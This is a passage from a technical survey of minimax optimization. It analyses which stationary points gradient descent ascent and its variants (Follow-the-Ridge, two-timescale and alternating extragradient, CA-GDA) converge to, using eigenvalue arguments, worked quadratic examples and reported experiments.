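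| Local minimax | local robust, Evtushenko's minimax | calm local minimax | −(x − y³)² at the origin |
| Local robust | stationary | local minimax or local maximin | −x² + xy + y² at the origin |
| Global minimax | Evtushenko's minimax | stationary | 0.2xy − cos y at (0, π) |
| Global minimax and stationary | Evtushenko's minimax | local minimax | x³y at (0, 1) |
| Stationary | none of the above | local robust | −x² + y² at the origin |

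## Which stationary points attract gradient descent ascent

If GDA with constant step sizes converges, its limit is a stationary point, because the iterates stop moving only where both partial gradients vanish. Whether GDA converges to a particular stationary point from nearby depends on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there, which for timescale ratio τ is

J_τ = [ −f_xx/τ  −f_xy/τ ; f_yx  f_yy ].

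If every eigenvalue has negative real part, the point attracts GDA when the steps are small enough. If some eigenvalue has positive real part, the point is unstable, and GDA can reach it only from exceptional starting points.

### One variable per player

When x and y are single numbers, both eigenvalues have negative real part exactly when their sum is negative and their product is positive. The sum is f_yy − f_xx/τ and the product is (f_xy² − f_xx f_yy)/τ, so the point attracts GDA exactly when

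f_xy² > f_xx f_yy and τ f_yy < f_xx.

Where f_yy is negative, the inequality on f_xy² is the Schur complement condition, so it holds at every strict local minimax point. The inequality that involves τ can fail at such a point. Take

f(x, y) = −ax²/2 + bxy − cy²/2, with a and c positive.

Consider f(x, y) = −(a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y² with a, c > 0, where x minimizes and y maximizes, and let τ be the ratio of the max-player's step size to the min-player's. The origin is a strict local minimax point when b² > ac, but it attracts GDA only when τ also exceeds a/c. The curvature in x drives x away from zero at a rate proportional to a/τ, while the curvature in y pulls y back at a rate proportional to c, and GDA converges only if the second rate is larger. For −x² + 5xy − y², a and c are both 2, so τ has to exceed 1. At τ = 1 the eigenvalues of the GDA dynamics are ±4.58i, and GDA spirals outward,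 as it does on xy.

The ratio a/c can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed τ works for every game. Jin and colleagues prove this with a = 2, b = 2/√τ and c = 1/τ, a game that requires a ratio above 2τ, twice the fixed value.

Flipping both curvature signs gives f(x, y) = ax²/2 + bxy + cy²/2. Now y = 0 minimizes f(0, ·), so it is the max-player's worst choice, yet the origin attracts GDA when b² > ac and τ < a/c. *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (Wang, Zhang and Ba, 2019) gives the example 3x² + 4xy + y², where a/c = 3 and both eigenvalues are −2 at τ = 1. If y rises above zero, the min-player lowers x, which makes ∇y f = 4x + 2y negative and brings y back down. The paper also considers −3x² + 4xy − y², whose origin is strict local minimax. Both eigenvalues are +2 in this case, so GDA moves away from the origin unless it starts there.

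The origin of 3x² + 4xy + y² is a strict local maximin point, so it would be a solution if the max-player moved first. With one variable per player, every attracting point of GDA that isn't strict local minimax is of this kind. If f_yy is negative at an attracting point, the point is strict local minimax. Otherwise, the inequality τ f_yy < f_xx makes f_xx positive, and the point is strict local maximin. At τ = 1, the update is symmetric between the players, so it doesn't distinguish between the two orders of play.

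With more variables, GDA can converge to a point that is a solution under neither order. Let each player control two numbers, and let

f = (3x₁² + 4x₁y₁ + y₁²) + (−x₂² + 4x₂y₂ − 3y₂²).

The variables x₁ and y₁ don't interact with x₂ and y₂, so each pair has its own 2 × 2 Jacobian. The pair (x₁, y₁) is stable for τ < 3, and (x₂, y₂) is stable for τ > 1/3. At τ = 1 all four eigenvalues equal −2. But the origin is not local minimax, because the max-player could gain by moving y₁ alone, and it is not local maximin, because the min-player could gain by moving x₂ alone. It is a local robust point. Jin and colleagues construct a similar game for every fixed τ.

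### Avoiding unstable points

In *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved a counterpart to Lee and colleagues' theorem on strict saddles for GDA with τ = 1. If ∇f is L-Lipschitz and η < 1/L, the set of starting points from which GDA converges to an unstable stationary point has measure zero.

The proof combines two facts. Near an unstable point, the starting points whose iterates stay nearby all lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which has measure zero. The GDA update is also locally invertible, so the starting points that reach this surface after any number of steps have measure zero too. The update is locally invertible because its Jacobian is I + ηJ, where J is the Hessian of f with the signs of its top rows reversed. The norm of ηJ is therefore below 1, so I + ηJ is nonsingular.

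The state of the optimistic method includes both the current and previous iterates. Daskalakis and Panageas prove the same avoidance result for this method under the extra assumption that the Hessian of f is invertible everywhere. Both results restrict where a convergent run can end, but neither guarantees convergence.

### Local Nash points and the optimistic method

Strict local Nash points attract GDA at every timescale ratio. To see why, rescale x by √τ, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and turns the Jacobian into

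[ −f_xx/τ  −f_xy/√τ ; f_yx/√τ  f_yy ].

Averaging this matrix with its transpose cancels the off-diagonal blocks and leaves −f_xx/τ and f_yy on the diagonal. Both blocks are negative definite at a strict local Nash point. No eigenvalue of the original matrix has a real part larger than the largest eigenvalue of that average, so all the real parts are negative. The interaction between the players can make GDA rotate around such a point but cannot make the point unstable for small steps.

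Daskalakis and Panageas extend this at τ = 1 to local Nash points that are not strict, provided that no eigenvalue has real part zero. The origin of xy shows why they need the proviso. They also prove that every stable point of GDA is stable for the optimistic method when η < 1/(2L), which gives the chain

local Nash ⊂ stable for GDA ⊂ stable for the optimistic method.

Both inclusions are strict. The second follows from a relation between the multipliers of the two methods. If GDA multiplies a displacement by 1 + r, then the optimistic method has two multipliers m, the roots of

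m² − (1 + 2r)m + r = 0.

For small r, the larger root is approximately 1 + r + r². When r is purely imaginary, r² is negative, which pulls the iterates inward and makes the optimistic method converge for the objective xy.

Optimistic gradient descent ascent (GDA) can also converge to points that are not solutions. Consider f(x, y) = x²/2 + 4xy + y²/2, minimized over x and maximized over y. At the origin, the Jacobian of the GDA vector field has eigenvalues ±3.87i, so GDA spirals away. The optimistic method converges to the origin, even though y = 0 minimizes f(0, y), which the max-player is trying to maximize.

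Daskalakis and Panageas ran both methods from 10,000 random starts on a polynomial with one variable per player. The table gives the share of runs that ended at each kind of point.

| Where the run ended | GDA | Optimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| Local Nash point | 78% | 35.4% |
| Not local Nash, stable for both methods | 19% | 29% |
| Not local Nash, stable only for the optimistic method | 0% | 25.8% |
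| No convergence | 3% | 9.8% |

One test used a random polynomial with five variables per player, built to have a local Nash point at the origin. The optimistic method reached that point from 87% of the starts, and GDA reached it from 79.3%. A method with a larger set of stable points can therefore still reach a local Nash point more often.

Counting only local Nash points as successes also makes GDA look worse than it is. Daskalakis and Panageas use f(x, y) = −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2 to show that GDA can converge to a point that is not a local Nash point. Here a = 0.25, b = 0.6 and c = 1, so b² exceeds ac and the origin is a strict local minimax point. The origin is therefore a solution of the sequential game, and it attracts GDA whenever τ exceeds 0.25.

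### Letting the max-player move much faster

Jin and colleagues prove that as τ tends to infinity, the attracting points of GDA become exactly the strict local minimax points of the sequential game, except possibly for stationary points where f_yy is singular.

The proof approximates the eigenvalues of J_τ for large τ. Suppose that f_yy is invertible, and let d₁ and d₂ be the numbers of variables in x and y. As τ grows, the top rows of J_τ shrink to zero, so d₂ of the eigenvalues approach those of f_yy and the other d₁ approach zero. Stability also depends on the signs of the real parts of these small eigenvalues, so the proof multiplies them by τ and takes the limit again. This shows that they are approximately −μ/τ, where μ runs over the eigenvalues of the Schur complement. All the eigenvalues of J_τ therefore have negative real parts for large τ exactly when f_yy is negative definite and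 the Schur complement is positive definite.

The two groups correspond to two stages of motion. First, y climbs to a nearby local maximum while x barely moves. Then y tracks its best response y(x) as x slowly descends f(x, y(x)), whose second derivative is the Schur complement. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) write in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that an equivalent result was already known in the theory of singularly perturbed systems, which studies differential equations that mix fast and slow variables.

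For −x² + 5xy − y², f_yy is −2 and the Schur complement is 10.5, so the eigenvalues should approach −2 and −10.5/τ. The table compares several ratios, and its last column gives the factor by which the distance to the origin shrinks per step in the long run, with the best η for each τ.

| τ | Eigenvalues of J_τ | Best factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.58i | above 1 (diverges) |
| 2 | −0.5 ± 3.20i | 0.988 |
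| 23 | −0.91 and −1 | 0.045 |
| 100 | −0.112 and −1.868 | 0.886 |
| 1,000 | −0.0106 and −1.987 | 0.989 |

The speed of GDA depends on τ, the ratio of the max-player's step size to the min-player's. When τ is just above the threshold for convergence, the iterates rotate around the solution, which forces the step size to be small. When τ is very large, the min-player hardly moves, and the number of steps grows in proportion to τ. GDA converges very quickly between these extremes, but the best ratio depends on second derivatives at the solution, which are not known in advance.

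In this example the eigenvalues are real for τ above about 23. Fiez and Ratliff observe that at a strict local minimax point the eigenvalues always become real at some finite ratio. They suggest that this may help explain why practitioners succeed when they combine a fast discriminator with momentum, which reuses part of the previous step and works best when the dynamics do not rotate.

When f_yy is singular, GDA can be repelled by a local minimax point or attracted to a point that is not local minimax. For −x² + 2xy, the origin is a calm local minimax point, but the eigenvalues sum to 2/τ, which is positive, so the origin repels GDA at every ratio τ. For x² + xy + y⁴, the origin is a local minimum in y and therefore not a local minimax point, yet it attracts GDA at every ratio. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) accordingly describes the stability guarantee as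 applying only to strict local minimax points.

### A finite ratio for a given point

The theorem of Jin and colleagues concerns the limit of an infinite ratio, but any actual run uses a finite ratio τ. Fiez and Ratliff prove a result for finite ratios that applies to each point separately. Suppose that f_yy and the Schur complement are both invertible at a stationary point. Then the point is a strict local minimax point if and only if there is a finite threshold τ* such that it attracts GDA for every τ > τ*.

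Fiez and Ratliff compute τ* by finding the values of τ at which stability can change. The eigenvalues of J_τ vary continuously with τ, so a stable point can lose its stability only when an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis. Because J_τ is real, its complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so at that value of τ either one eigenvalue is zero or two eigenvalues, iω and −iω, sum to zero. To detect this, Fiez and Ratliff build a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums λᵢ + λⱼ of eigenvalues of J_τ. Its determinant is a guard map, meaning a function that is zero whenever J_τ is on the boundary of stability.

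For fixed second derivatives, finding the zeros of the guard map reduces to an ordinary eigenvalue problem for a matrix with d₁d₂ rows. The threshold τ* is the matrix's largest positive real eigenvalue, or zero if it has none. With one variable per player, the matrix is a single number, equal to a/c for −ax²/2 + bxy − cy²/2. Fiez and Ratliff work through a quadratic game with two variables per player in which τ* = 2.

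The calculation is hard to use for tuning because it requires the second derivatives at a solution the algorithm has not yet found. The matrix is also very large for any neural network. With 1,000 parameters per player, it would have a million rows. If a game has finitely many strict local minimax points, the largest of their thresholds makes all of them attract GDA, but computing it requires knowing all the points.

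Fiez and Ratliff also show that if a stationary point attracts GDA at τ = 1 but is not strict local minimax, and the same matrices are invertible, then it is unstable for all τ above some finite τ₀. In one of their examples, a game with two variables per player has two strict local Nash points and a third stationary point that is neither minimax nor maximin. The third point attracts GDA at τ = 1 and becomes unstable once τ exceeds 2, while the two Nash points attract GDA throughout. They give a general formula for a sufficient τ₀, but the point may become unstable at a smaller τ, and they leave the exact threshold open.

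Above τ*, GDA with a small enough step converges at a geometric rate from a neighbourhood of the solution, so it gets within distance ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small. Fiez and Ratliff also prove local convergence with noisy gradients, for step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate while their ratio stays fixed. Earlier results for noisy gradients let the ratio grow without bound. Fiez and Ratliff argue that this works badly in practice because the fast player converges too quickly. In a GAN, a discriminator that has converged may give the generator too little gradient to learn from.

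For GANs with a gradient penalty on the discriminator, the equilibrium is, under standard assumptions, provably strict local minimax and attracts GDA at every ratio τ. Near such an equilibrium, changing τ can affect the speed of convergence but not whether the point is stable. In experiments on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), τ nevertheless had a significant effect on training, and its best value depended on the strength of the penalty. These experiments measured the quality of the generated images, so they do not show what kind of stationary point, if any, training had reached.

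### Follow-the-Ridge

A large τ slows the min-player enough for the max-player to keep up. Wang and colleagues instead adjust the max-player's step to account for the min-player's move. They define a ridge as the set of points where y is a local best response to x. Every local minimax point lies on a ridge, but an ordinary GDA step moves off the ridge because ∇y f is zero there, so only x changes.

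If x changes by u, the best response changes by −f_yy⁻¹ f_yx u. The min-player's step is u = −η_x ∇x f, so the update, called Follow-the-Ridge, is

x ← x − η_x ∇x f,
y ← y + η_y ∇y f + η_x f_yy⁻¹ f_yx ∇x f.

The last term moves y along the ridge as x moves, and the ordinary ascent term moves y toward the ridge if y is not already on it.

After a change of coordinates, the Jacobian of this update is block triangular. Its eigenvalues are those of I + η_y f_yy and I − η_x S, where S is the Schur complement. The eigenvalues of GDA approach a split into these two groups as τ grows, but here the split is exact for every τ. Since f_yy and S are symmetric, all the eigenvalues are real, so the iterates do not rotate near the solution.

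Wang and colleagues prove that, if f_yy is invertible and the step sizes are suitable, every strictly stable point of Follow-the-Ridge is a local minimax point and every local minimax point is stable.

When η_x = η_y, the Follow-the-Ridge correction changes both of GDA's eigenvalues at the origin from +2 to −2 on −3x² + 4xy − y², so the origin attracts instead of repelling. On 3x² + 4xy + y², the correction changes both from −2 to +2, and the origin no longer attracts. If f is quadratic with one variable per player, the step sizes can make both multipliers of the Follow-the-Ridge update zero. For example, on −x² + 5xy − y², Follow-the-Ridge with η_x = 2/21 and η_y = 1/2 reaches the origin in two steps from any start.

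Real eigenvalues also make it possible to speed up Follow-the-Ridge with ordinary momentum. Let κ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the full Hessian divided by the smallest eigenvalue among those of −f_yy and S. Near a strict local minimax point, Follow-the-Ridge needs on the order of κ² steps to reduce the error by a constant factor, and momentum lowers this to order κ. The guarantee still holds if one rescales the gradients by fixed positive definite matrices. This is relevant to GANs because the optimizers used to train them also rescale gradients, though not by fixed matrices.

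However, the correction requires solving a linear system with the matrix f_yy at every step. For a discriminator with a million parameters, this matrix has 10¹² entries, too many to store, so the system has to be solved iteratively. Iterative solvers need only products of f_yy with vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a few gradient evaluations. The correction can also become very large where f_yy is close to singular.

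In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GAN training converged better with Follow-the-Ridge than with other recent minimax methods. Follow-the-Ridge suits models whose second derivatives have explicit formulas. *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) includes it among the algorithms for training a generative model based on quantum states, and gives the formulas that the update needs.

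### Methods that aim only at local Nash points

Other methods use curvature to leave every stationary point that is not local Nash. Adolphs, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Local Saddle Point Optimization*, motivate theirs with

f(x, y) = 2x² + y² + 4xy + (4/3)y³ − y⁴/4.

This function has three stationary points, and only the one near (−3.41, 3.41) is a local Nash equilibrium. GDA with τ = 1 can converge to the origin instead, where y = 0 is a local minimum for the max-player. Adding random noise to the gradients, a standard way of escaping saddle points in minimization, does not help because the origin is stable.

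Their method adds an extra step to GDA whenever a player has curvature of the wrong sign. Let λ_x be the smallest eigenvalue of f_xx, v_x its unit eigenvector and ρ_x a Lipschitz constant for f_xx. If λ_x is negative, the min-player adds

(λ_x / 2ρ_x) · sgn(v_xᵀ ∇x f) · v_x

to its usual step. Since λ_x is negative, this moves x downhill along the direction of most negative curvature. The max-player does the same with the largest eigenvalue of f_yy if that eigenvalue is positive, and moves uphill. The sign function never takes the value zero, so the method leaves even an exact stationary point if the curvature is wrong. Near a strict local Nash point both extra steps vanish, and the method reduces to GDA.

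The method requires one extreme eigenvector for each player at every iteration. Adolphs and colleagues note that these can be approximated with Hessian-vector products, without storing or inverting a matrix. They prove that the method does not converge to unwanted stationary points, but they do not prove that it converges.

In this example, increasing the timescale ratio τ is a simpler remedy. At the origin, f_xx = 4 and f_yy = 2, so the origin becomes unstable once τ exceeds 2. The remaining stationary point, near (−0.59, 0.59), is unstable at every ratio, so only the local Nash point then attracts GDA.

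Jin and colleagues mention another Hessian-based method, by Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), whose stable points are likewise exactly the local Nash points. One way to obtain this property is to remove the interaction between the players from the linearized dynamics. With τ = 1, consider the modified field

½(V + Jᵀ J⁻¹ V).

Near a stationary point z* where J is invertible, V is approximately J(z − z*), so the modified field is approximately ½(J + Jᵀ)(z − z*). The off-diagonal blocks cancel, leaving −f_xx and f_yy on the diagonal, so the point is strictly stable exactly when it is a strict local Nash equilibrium. Computing the field requires solving a linear system in both players' variables, which is larger than the one in Follow-the-Ridge.

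Many sequential solutions are solutions only because of the interaction between the players, so a method that removes the interaction can miss them. A method that seeks only local Nash points will leave the origin of −x² + 5xy − y², which GDA reaches using only gradients once τ exceeds 1. On sin(x + y), which has no local Nash points, such a method has no point to converge to.

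## Finding local minimax points when the max-player's curvature is singular

The large-τ guarantees for GDA assume that f_yy is invertible. If f_yy is negative semidefinite but singular, the max-player's payoff is flat to second order along some directions when x is fixed. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, argue that points with singular f_yy may matter in overparameterized training, where models have more parameters than they need to fit the data.

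The simplest family of examples is

f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + bxy, with b ≠ 0.

The family f(x, y) = ax²/2 + bxy, with b ≠ 0, contains xy (a = 0, b = 1) and −x² + 2xy (a = −2, b = 2). For every a, the origin is a calm local minimax point, meaning that the max-player's response need only be proportional to the min-player's move. If a is negative, the response y = |a|x/(2b) brings the payoff back to zero.

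The eigenvalues of J_τ have sum −a/τ and product b²/τ, so for large τ they are approximately

λ ≈ −a/(2τ) ± ib/√τ.

When f_yy is invertible, each eigenvalue approaches either an eigenvalue of f_yy or zero at the rate 1/τ. Here both shrink like 1/√τ, and they are almost purely imaginary. The squared modulus of a GDA multiplier is

|1 + ηλ|² = 1 − η(a − ηb²)/τ,

so the origin attracts GDA only if a > ηb². Increasing τ slows the drift away from the origin but cannot reverse it. For xy, a is zero and the condition fails at every step size.

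### The refined second-order condition

Suppose again that the min-player makes a small move u from a stationary point and the max-player answers with v. The interaction between the players contributes uᵀf_xy v to the second-order change in payoff. If this term is nonzero for some flat direction v, the max-player can gain by moving along that direction at no second-order cost. A response of a large enough multiple of ‖u‖ then outweighs any negative curvature in x. The only moves u that need testing are those for which uᵀf_xy v = 0 in every flat direction v. The best response to such a move is v = −f_yy† f_yx u, where the pseudoinverse f_yy† inverts f_yy in the curved directions and is zero in the flat ones. The resulting payoff change is ½ uᵀSu, with

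S = f_xx − f_xy f_yy† f_yx.

Chae and colleagues define the restricted Schur complement as S_res = UᵀSU, where the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the moves that need testing. They prove that every calm local minimax point has f_yy negative semidefinite and S_res positive semidefinite. If f_yy is invertible, S_res is the ordinary Schur complement. If no moves need testing, as in the family above, the condition on S_res holds automatically. The condition is equivalent to the one Ma and colleagues derived for smooth, unconstrained problems, but S_res also appears in the eigenvalues that govern the algorithms.

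For an example where the test fails, take

f = −x₁² + x₁y₁ − x₂² + x₂y₂ − y₂².

The max-player can answer any change in x₁ through the flat variable y₁. A change in x₂ alone does not interact with y₁, so that direction must be tested, and there S_res = −2 + ½ = −1.5. Since this is negative, the origin is not a calm local minimax point. It is not a local minimax point of any kind either, because when x₁ = 0 the payoff is at most −0.75x₂² whatever the max-player does.

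### Two-timescale extragradient

The two-timescale extragradient method applies separate step sizes to both halves of an extragradient step:

x̂ = x − (η/τ)∇x f(x, y), ŷ = y + η∇y f(x, y),
x ← x − (η/τ)∇x f(x̂, ŷ), y ← y + η∇y f(x̂, ŷ).

To find its stable points, Chae and colleagues extend the eigenvalue analysis of Jin and colleagues to singular f_yy. They assume that at least one of f_yy and S_res is invertible. As τ grows, the eigenvalues of J_τ then fall into these groups:

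- some approach the nonzero eigenvalues of f_yy
- some are approximately −μ/τ, where μ is an eigenvalue of S_res
- some come in pairs ±iσ/√τ, where σ is a nonzero singular value of the part of f_xy that involves flat directions
- any others are exactly zero.

The refined condition controls the signs of the first two groups but says nothing about the imaginary pairs, whose stability depends on their much smaller real parts. An extragradient step multiplies a displacement by 1 + ηλ + η²λ². In the example family, the squared modulus of this multiplier is approximately

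1 − η(a + ηb²)/τ

for large τ, so the origin attracts if a > −ηb². The trial step has replaced GDA's outward push with an inward pull of the same size. It can therefore compensate for some negative curvature in x, but only up to a limit set by the step size.

In general, let s₀ be the largest limit of Re(1/λ) over the imaginary pairs as τ → ∞. For the family, s₀ = −a/(2b²). Suppose that the Hessian norm is at most L everywhere and that the full Hessian, in x and y together, is nonsingular at the stationary point. Under these assumptions and the one above, Chae and colleagues prove that the following statements are equivalent:

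- The point satisfies the refined condition, and s₀ < 1/(2L).
- There is some η* < 1/L such that, for every η between η* and 1/L, the point is strictly linearly stable for all sufficiently large τ.

They also consider stationary points where f_yy has a positive eigenvalue or S_res has a negative one. They prove that if η < 0.618/L and τ is large enough, the set of starting points from which the method converges to such a point has measure zero.

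Only the linear stability test requires the full Hessian to be nonsingular. The function ½x₁² + x₂y₂ − ½(y₁ − y₃)² has a line of local minimax points where its Hessian is singular. Chae and colleagues show that two-timescale extragradient still converges to them because the function satisfies the Minty condition, a global condition on the gradient field that a later section covers.

The limit on s₀ excludes the function −x² + 2xy. For this function, L ≈ 3.24, so η must be below 0.31, but the condition a > −ηb² requires η > 0.5. The origin repels the method at every permitted step size and every τ ≥ 1. With a step size of 0.6 and τ = 100, the origin would attract the method, but the general theory doesn't cover steps that large.

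### Alternating updates and a growing timescale ratio

Kim and Kim (2024), in *Double-Step Alternating Extragradient with Increasing Timescale Separation for Finding Local Minimax Points*, look for a stronger way to move the imaginary eigenvalue pairs into the stable region. One candidate is a penalty (c/√τ)‖y‖² on the max-player. It shifts the pairs' real parts left by order 1/√τ, which exceeds any destabilizing term of order 1/τ once τ is large. A penalty of order 1/τ would be too weak. However, the penalty changes the problem's stationary points.

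Their method obtains the same damping without moving the stationary points. Wherever extragradient uses ∇y f(x, y), it uses

∇y f(x − (η/√τ)∇x f(x, y), y).

The max-player responds to a look-ahead value of x that is √τ times as far from the current x as the min-player actually moves. At a stationary point, ∇x f is zero, so the look-ahead has no effect. In ordinary alternating updates, the max-player responds to the min-player's actual step, of size η/τ, which gives damping of only order 1/τ.

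For f = xy, ∇x f = y, so the max-player's gradient becomes x − (η/√τ)y, and the second term pulls y toward zero. For the whole family the real part of the eigenvalues is

−a/(2τ) − ηb²/(2√τ),

which is negative for any a once √τ exceeds |a|/(ηb²).

| Method, for large τ | The origin of (a/2)x² + bxy attracts if | −x² + 2xy with η below 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | a > ηb² | repels |
| Two-timescale extragradient | a > −ηb² | repels |
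| Double-step alternating extragradient | always | attracts |

Kim and Kim prove that this holds generally, without the condition on s₀. Under the same nondegeneracy assumptions, a stationary point satisfies the refined condition if and only if it attracts the method for every η < 1/L and all sufficiently large τ.

How large τ must be still depends on second derivatives at the unknown solution, so Kim and Kim let τ grow during the run. It grows with the iteration number k as k^(1/(2+2c)) for some c > 0, which is slightly slower than √k. If f has continuous third derivatives, points that satisfy the refined condition and the nondegeneracy assumptions still attract the method. The error falls at the rate e^(−2√k)/√k, which is slower than the geometric rate for fixed τ. In their experiment on −x² + 2xy, the alternating method reached the origin with τ = 20 and with growing τ, but not with τ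 = 2. GDA, two-timescale extragradient and ordinary alternating extragradient did not reach it either.

With a fixed, sufficiently large τ and small enough steps, the alternating method almost surely avoids points that violate the refined condition. Kim and Kim leave open whether this also holds when τ grows, because their proof relies on a theorem that applies only when the update rule stays the same at every step.

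### The open problem

In an open problem presented at the Conference on Learning Theory, Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) asked whether any first-order method converges to local minimax points and to nothing else. A first-order method may use function values and gradients. The model is gradient descent, which almost surely avoids strict saddles in minimization.

Second-order conditions cannot answer the question, because they do not determine which points are local minimax. Compare

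x² + xy − y⁴ and x² + xy + y⁴

at the origin. The two functions have the same first and second derivatives there, and both satisfy the refined condition. The origin is a local Nash point of the first function but, as noted earlier, not even a local minimax point of the second. GDA and both extragradient methods have the same linearization at the origin in both cases, and for small steps and large τ they converge to it in both.

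Hu and Simchi-Levi show that if the full Hessian is nonsingular at a stationary point (x*, y*) and y* is a local maximum of f(x*, ·), then the point is calm local minimax if and only if S_res is positive definite. The second derivatives therefore leave undecided only whether y* is a local maximum, which depends on higher-order terms in the flat directions.

Chae and colleagues also ask whether local minimax points are the right target. In their example, −(a/2)x² + cxy with a > 0 and c ≠ 0, the origin is a local minimax point, but it is not a global one if y must stay in [−1, 1] and x can go beyond 2|c|/a. They suggest a "local restricted minimax point", at which the max-player may respond only in the range of f_yy, and so not along flat directions. The origin is not a local restricted minimax point.

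That example is a weak reason to change the definition. The strict local minimax point of −x² + 5xy − y² has the same defect. If y must stay in [−1, 1], the min-player can push the payoff below zero by choosing |x| > 4.8. In both cases the bound on y prevents the max-player from answering a large move, which is little evidence about small moves. The restricted notion also forbids responses along flat directions, where curvature reduces the max-player's payoff least.

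### An auxiliary variable and a random comparison

Hu and Simchi-Levi give a partial answer to the open problem with a method called comparison-augmented gradient descent ascent (CA-GDA). Its gradient update pulls y toward an auxiliary variable r, which slowly follows y:

x⁺ = x − (η/τ)∇x f(x, y),
ỹ = y + η∇y f(x, y) − ηs(y − r),
r⁺ = r + (ηs/τ)(y − r).

The step size is η = 1/(4L), and s is the strength of the pull. The method sets s = L/√τ, so the pull has the same order as Kim and Kim's penalty. That penalty always pulls y toward 0, whereas this method pulls y toward r, which moves. When the iterates stop changing, r equals y and the pull vanishes, leaving the original conditions ∇x f = 0 and ∇y f = 0.

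On f = xy with L = 1, s = 1/2 and τ = 4, the three multipliers of this update are 0.954 and 0.945 ± 0.087i. All have modulus below 1, so the iterates converge to the origin, and their distance from it eventually shrinks by about 5% per step. The update needs one gradient per step, while extragradient needs two.

The gradient update alone would still converge to the origin of x² + xy + y⁴. CA-GDA therefore tests whether the max-player could do better nearby. It draws a random point U from the unit ball, forms ŷ = ỹ + ℓU for a sampling radius ℓ, and moves the max-player to ŷ if

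f(x⁺, ŷ) > f(x⁺, ỹ) + ϑ.

Otherwise it keeps ỹ. The test takes two function values, so the method is still first-order.

The margin ϑ has to be small enough to reveal a real improvement near a wrong point, but large enough to prevent pointless jumps near a solution. Hu and Simchi-Levi use

ϑ = ℓ√(Lℓg), where g = ‖∇f(x, y)‖ + s‖y − r‖.

The quantity g measures how far the iterate is from rest. Near a solution with nonsingular Hessian, g is at least ce for some constant c > 0, where e is the distance to the solution. If ℓ is small enough, no jump of length up to ℓ can raise f at the solution. At distance e, such a jump can therefore gain at most 2Lℓe. This bound shrinks like e, whereas the margin shrinks only like √e, so the margin is larger once e ≤ cℓ/(4L). From then on, the method rejects every jump and uses only the gradient update.

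Near a wrong point where y is not a local maximum, some jumps gain a fixed positive amount even as the margin tends to zero. The method draws such a jump with positive probability at every step, so it almost surely leaves the area eventually.

### Choosing the parameters by restarts

The right values of s, τ and ℓ depend on the solution. In particular, ℓ must not exceed the radius within which y* is a maximum. CA-GDA searches for suitable values in a series of trials, each with a single scale γ that sets

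s = Lγ, τ = 1/γ², ℓ = γ.

A trial starts from a centre, a triple (x, y, r), and computes g there. It sets α to the smaller of 1/2 and (g/L)^(1/3), and moves the centre by a random displacement of length at most α³. It then runs the updates as long as step n, counted from zero, has length at most

α²(1 − α)ⁿ.

If a step exceeds its length limit, the method discards that step and starts a new trial. The length limits add up to α, so a trial that never exceeds them travels a finite distance and converges. Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that such a trial always converges to a stationary point.

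The first K trials use the scales 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each starting from the point where the previous one stopped. K is larger when the initial gradient is smaller, which gives the method more local attempts when it starts near a solution. If all K trials fail, each later trial starts from a point drawn from a normal distribution centred on the original starting point, with identity covariance. Each also draws a new scale, which is 2⁻ᵐ with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

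### Local and global convergence

Both theorems assume that f is twice continuously differentiable and that its Hessian norm is at most L everywhere. The algorithm requires such an L as input.

The local theorem applies to a calm local minimax point where the full Hessian is nonsingular, though f_yy may be singular. If CA-GDA starts close enough to this point, with r = y, it converges to the point after a bounded number of restarts, none of which uses the normal distribution. In the final trial, the distance to the point after n steps is at most α(1 − α)ⁿ. This holds for every outcome of the random draws and requires no assumptions about other stationary points.

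The global theorem further assumes that f has at least one calm local minimax point and that the full Hessian is nonsingular at every stationary point. From any starting point that is not stationary, CA-GDA then restarts only finitely many times with probability one, and the whole sequence converges to a calm local minimax point. The last trial again converges geometrically.

The proof of the global theorem rules out two kinds of wrong limit. If y* is not a local maximum, the random comparisons eventually move the iterates away. If y* is a local maximum but S_res has a negative eigenvalue, the gradient update has a multiplier greater than 1, so it can converge to the point only from a set of measure zero. The random displacement at the start of each trial avoids this set with probability one. Because every stationary point is nondegenerate, the stationary points are isolated and at most countably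 many, so the method avoids all the wrong ones at once.

The answer to the open problem is yes for functions that satisfy these assumptions. Two-timescale and alternating extragradient could guarantee only that the points they find satisfy the refined condition.

### Experiments

Hu and Simchi-Levi tested the method on

f₁(x, y) = x²/2 + xy + p(y), with p(y) = 2ρ²(1 − cos(y/ρ))² and ρ = 0.1.

Near zero, p(y) is approximately 50y⁴, so the origin is the same kind of trap as for x² + xy + y⁴. Unlike y⁴, p has a bounded second derivative, as the theorems require. The solutions are (−0.277, 0.277) and (0.277, −0.277), both strict local minimax points.

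They ran CA-GDA and both extragradient methods for 300,000 iterations from the same 30 starting points, all about 0.00014 from the origin. Two-timescale extragradient used τ = 20, and the alternating method used its growing schedule. Both extragradient methods approached the origin, while CA-GDA moved away from it and approached a solution. Within the sampling radius of 1/16, a jump from the origin gains at most about 0.0007, so the comparison must be sensitive to very small improvements.

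The experiment shows that CA-GDA can escape the trap where the other methods cannot. Because the starting points were deliberately close to the trap, the experiment does not measure how often any of the methods would fall into it from an ordinary start.

A second function has two variables per player and solutions with singular f_yy:

f₂ = −x₁²/2 + x₁y₁ − p(y₁) + x₂²/2 + x₂y₂ + p(y₂).

At each solution, x₁ and y₁ are zero and (x₂, y₂) is one of the two solutions of f₁. CA-GDA approached these solutions. With both extragradient methods, (x₂, y₂) approached the trap at zero while (x₁, y₁) oscillated.

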